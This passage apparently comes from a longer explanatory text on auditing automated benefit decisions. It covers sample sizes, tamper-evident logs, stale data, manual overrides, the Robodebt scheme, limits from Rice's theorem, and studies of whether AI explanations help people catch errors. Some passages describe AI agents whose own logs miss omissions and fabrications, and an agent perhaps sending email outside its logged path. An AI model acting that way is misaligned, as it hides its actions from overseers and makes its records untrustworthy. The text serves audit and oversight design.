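0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So she has to draw 299 cases, whether the city made ten thousand decisions or ten million. If all 299 are sound, she can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the city's justifications are false, but she can't conclude that none are. If one in a thousand is false, a sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of including a false one, and she would need 2,995 cases for a 95% chance.

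The calculation fails if the city chooses the cases. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 justifications are false and it knows which ones. It can hand over 299 of the other 9,900, and the audit will find nothing. The city can get the same result less openly by claiming it can't find certain files and offering replacements, so the auditor should count a missing file as a failure. The city should also commit to the full, numbered list of decisions before anyone draws the sample. If it knew which numbers had been drawn, it could assign them to sound cases.

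A random sample can easily miss errors that cluster in a small group. Suppose the city makes 100,000 decisions, and its program wrongly refuses all 50 applicants who live on houseboats. That is an error rate of 0.05%, so a random sample of 299 has a 14% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would need to sample 5,990 cases for a 95% chance. If she sampled houseboat residents separately, one case would be enough, but she would first have to think of checking that group.

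Clustering does even more harm if the auditor saves time by visiting only a few offices. Suppose one of the city's 50 district offices produced all the false justifications. An auditor who picks three offices at random and reads 100 files at each has 300 cases, but only a 6% chance of visiting that office. Her cases aren't independent, because they all come from the same three offices.

### Decisions that are missing from the record

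No sample can include a decision that isn't on the list. Many systems protect their records with a hash chain, in which each record *e* gets a hash that also covers the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*).

Changing an earlier record changes every later hash, so a verifier will notice. But if the last few records disappear, the rest of the chain is still intact.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, showed this on a system that decides whether AI agents may take particular actions. Shaw first set the database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then made it crash. Over five runs, the system lost the records of seven decisions it had already sent out, yet every chain still passed verification. When the system answered only after saving the record, no records went missing in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and about 156,000 requests. This made the system slower,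 but on a laptop it could still handle about 58 decisions a second for one organisation, or about five million a day, which is more than most benefit agencies need.

The complete record included 287 decisions that never reached the program that had requested them and 4,548 that arrived after the program had stopped waiting. An auditor therefore can't assume that a recorded decision took effect.

Saving records first protects against crashes, but not against an operator who leaves something out on purpose. Zhao and colleagues prove that no log can rule this out if only the audited party writes it. For example, the city's log for March might show that it refused 400 people and tested the income of each. The log would be identical if the city had also refused Ana without a test and left her out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would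 be wrong in the second. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a hash chain over an AI agent's own log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

A benefits office has several sources for a second record. Applicants hold their own decision letters. If the city signs them digitally, Ana can prove that it refused her even if its list omits her. The bank has a record of every payment. A post office or a web portal run by someone else can keep receipts for applications, which would reveal people who applied and never got an answer.

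The auditor should look for mismatches between payments and recorded approvals. A payment without an approval suggests that someone bypassed the system, and an approval without a payment suggests that someone stopped the money afterwards. Comparing names with an independent population register can also expose invented people, like the false entries that could win a visa lottery.

A mismatch between records doesn't always show what happened. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent's log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A checker can't reach a verdict on that email until another record shows who sent it.

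### Old data and manual overrides

A proof about a computation takes the inputs as given. Suppose Ana lost her job in October, but the city's file still contains her payslips from the summer. The city commits to the old figures, the program averages them correctly, and the checker accepts the proof. Ana would spot the mistake if the city showed her the data before deciding. The record should also give a date for each input, so that the checker can reject anything older than the policy allows.

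The employer can also sign each payslip digitally, and the city can prove that its program read the signed figure. This prevents the city from altering Ana's salary, but the figure could still be wrong, because a signature shows only who supplied it.

Public records already contain inputs that their authors know to be false. Brandes examined 25 statements by online platforms. In one, the platform explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision so that it could upload the form. Another had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Both statements appeared in the EU database.

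Influences outside the program are harder to find. An official might change a result by hand, hold back a file for months, or phone a colleague and ask for a second look at one applicant. A proof that ends with the program's output doesn't cover any of this, so the evidence has to extend to the letter or the payment. The city should treat each override as a separate decision and record who made it, what they changed and why.

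The record of an override also has to come from a system that the official doesn't control. In Zhao and colleagues' email example, the agent's own interface logged that a user had clicked "confirm", but the server that issues permissions had no permission on file. The log entry showed only that someone using that account had clicked. Even a proper permission doesn't show what the person understood when giving it. An auditor can learn more by comparing cases, for instance checking whether one official overrides approvals far more often for applicants from certain postcodes.

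### Robodebt

An agency can apply the same rule to everyone, using accurate data, and still be wrong because the rule misstates the law. This happened in Australia between July 2015 and November 2019, when the government used an automated system that became known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits.

The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system used tax office records of earnings over longer periods. It spread these earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, and the tax office correctly recorded A$13,000 for the year. The system divided this by 26 and got A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights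 she was out of work. If she didn't explain the difference, the government decided that she owed it money.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

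These decisions would have passed under most of the methods in the earlier sections. The government could have committed to the program in advance and proved that it ran the program on genuine tax data. It could even have proved that the program met its specification, if the specification prescribed averaging.

To find the flaw, someone had to compare the specification with the statute. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The judge thought the flaw should have been obvious to the officials in charge, because many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work. An auditor without legal training could have found it by comparing the averaged figures with real payslips for a few hundred randomly chosen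 people.

Individuals did find what the justification left out. A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each successful appeal corrected one debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. The scheme continued despite legal advice to the government that the method was unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts in this way.

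The case also shows how much a check depends on the evidence the verifier can see. In 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, then uncovered new evidence. In 2026, the court set aside the first settlement and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covered a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law.

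### What no test can find in an arbitrary program

Robodebt's flaw was in a method that anyone could describe in a sentence. When a flaw is hidden in a program's code, an auditor can't rely on a general tool to find it, because no tool can determine for every program whether it ever breaks the law.

The reason is that, as Alan Turing proved, no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, *H*, existed. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of another program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. *D* runs forever if *H* outputs yes and stops if *H* outputs no. When *D* is given its own text, it stops exactly if *H* outputs that it doesn't, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

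Rice's theorem extends this to everything that some programs do and others don't. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program ever refuses an applicant. To find out whether a program *P* stops, one could write a new program that runs *P*, ignores its result and then refuses every applicant. The new program refuses an applicant if and only if *P* stops. Applying the tool to it would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

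The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent an auditor from checking a particular program, especially one designed to be checked. Kroll and colleagues recommend reading the code to group the inputs that the program treats alike, then running the program on one input from each group. Suppose the code shows that the city's program reads only Ana's average income and compares it once with €1,400. All incomes up to €1,400 then lead to one result and all higher incomes to another, so two runs are enough.

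Without the code, an auditor could run the program on thousands of incomes and postcodes and still miss an instruction to refuse one particular person. Even experts who have the code can miss what its author wants to hide. Kroll and colleagues mention a regular contest in which programmers write malicious code that looks innocent. They also mention back doors in network security devices that went unnoticed for years despite expert review. The city's program should therefore be short, be written in a simple language and read only the data the policy requires.

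An auditor can also require the city to supply a proof that its program has a property such as ignoring postcodes. She then only has to check the proof, and can reject any program without a valid one. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because she will also reject some programs that have the property but whose developers couldn't prove it. Certificates avoid the theorem's limit in another way, because the auditor checks a single output instead of the program.

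For many learned models, the obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A model with a fixed number of layers always stops, so if it reads 20 yes-or-no features, an auditor can run it on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. With 60 features, testing every input would take about 36,500 years at a million runs a second.

### Do people notice wrong decisions when they get reasons?

People do much of the checking, because it requires judging whether a document supports a statement or whether a fact is missing. In many experiments, people receive advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and then make the decision themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help in such cases only if they make the answer easier to verify.

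Fok and Weld's best example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that the maze has a solution, a person who doubts this has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate. Like many certificates, it can only confirm the claim, since a faulty path doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

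Most explanations in these experiments don't let people verify the answer. A judge can learn something about the calculation from a list of the features that raised a defendant's risk score, but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether a person and an AI system did better together than either did alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. In the other 24, they either didn't or did just as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already public, so the pattern supports their theory but doesn't test it independently.

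Newer experiments mostly fit the theory. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, they answered 48.8% correctly but were more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow the AI more often, mostly when it was wrong.

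An explanation can also make people faster without making them better at catching mistakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking an AI's answers: passages from source documents and explanations written by a language model. Both saved time without lowering overall accuracy, but people who read the model's explanations were worse at detecting its errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly suggests that showing people the evidence gives them some protection, because they can see when an explanation takes it out of context. That study tested explanations from only one type of model, and a more persuasive model might do more harm.

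Showing people arguments against an answer also helps them avoid accepting a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often the answers people accepted were wrong. Seeing the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, led people to accept more wrong answers. Accepted answers were wrong least often when people saw points both for and against the answer.

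*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did find that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone from 60% correct to about 63.5%. The effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from no improvement to a 33% increase in the odds. Explanations changed how often people followed correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, so the improvement didn't come from better judgement of the advice. If most advice is right, people can make more correct decisions just by following it more often.

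Making people more suspicious of an AI's answers isn't enough. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. These attempts reduced blind trust but didn't make people better at trusting the system only when it was right.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, Ana knows her own income and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. An official who reviews 80 refusals a day is in much the same position as the participants, and a well-written letter may make him less likely to find an error. His screen should therefore show the three payslips, the average and the limit, followed by anything in the file that favours the applicant. It should also list every condition that counted against her, because a lender or a city can choose which of several true reasons to mention.

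An audit also needs more cases if the auditor misses some false justifications. If 1% of justifications are false, an auditor who recognises only half of the false ones she reads needs 598 cases instead of 299. More cases won't help her find a kind of mistake she always overlooks.

### After a failed check

A failed check doesn't prove the decision was wrong. If the checker rejects the city's proof about Ana, the city may have cheated, but it may also have sent a damaged file or used an old version of the software. The city should get a short deadline to supply a valid justification. If it misses the deadline, an official who had no part in the refusal should decide the case again from the original documents.

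While a decision is under review, the agency should bear the uncertainty, because it has the records and chose the system. Under Robodebt the benefit recipient bore it, because a suspected overpayment became a debt if the recipient didn't respond. A missing or invalid justification should instead count against the agency. The agency shouldn't collect a debt it can't justify, and during the review it should resume any payment it has stopped.

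If the fault is in the rule, the city has to correct more than Ana's case. Each proof refers to the commitment for the program that decided the case, so the city can list everyone whose case was decided by the faulty version. It should recalculate all of these cases without waiting for complaints, since many people never appeal. The city should also act quickly. The 2026 judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt debts, and the court approved the compensation almost 11 years after the scheme began.

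An appeal body needs the power to order such a general correction, or at least to refer a repeated error to someone who can. It also needs a way to enforce its orders. The woman who challenged Dun & Bradstreet won in 2019, but got no new information because the enforcement authority refused to act.

Penalties are for operators that falsify records, withhold opening keys or continue with a rule after learning that it is unlawful. Their size should depend on the chance of detection. Suppose a company gains €1 million by wrongly refusing a small group, and an audit has a 14% chance of detecting this, as with the houseboats. A fine of €2 million would cost the company €280,000 on average, so cheating would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed about €7.1 million to change that. A fine on a public agency comes out of taxes and may not deter the officials responsible, so they also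 need to face personal consequences, such as dismissal.
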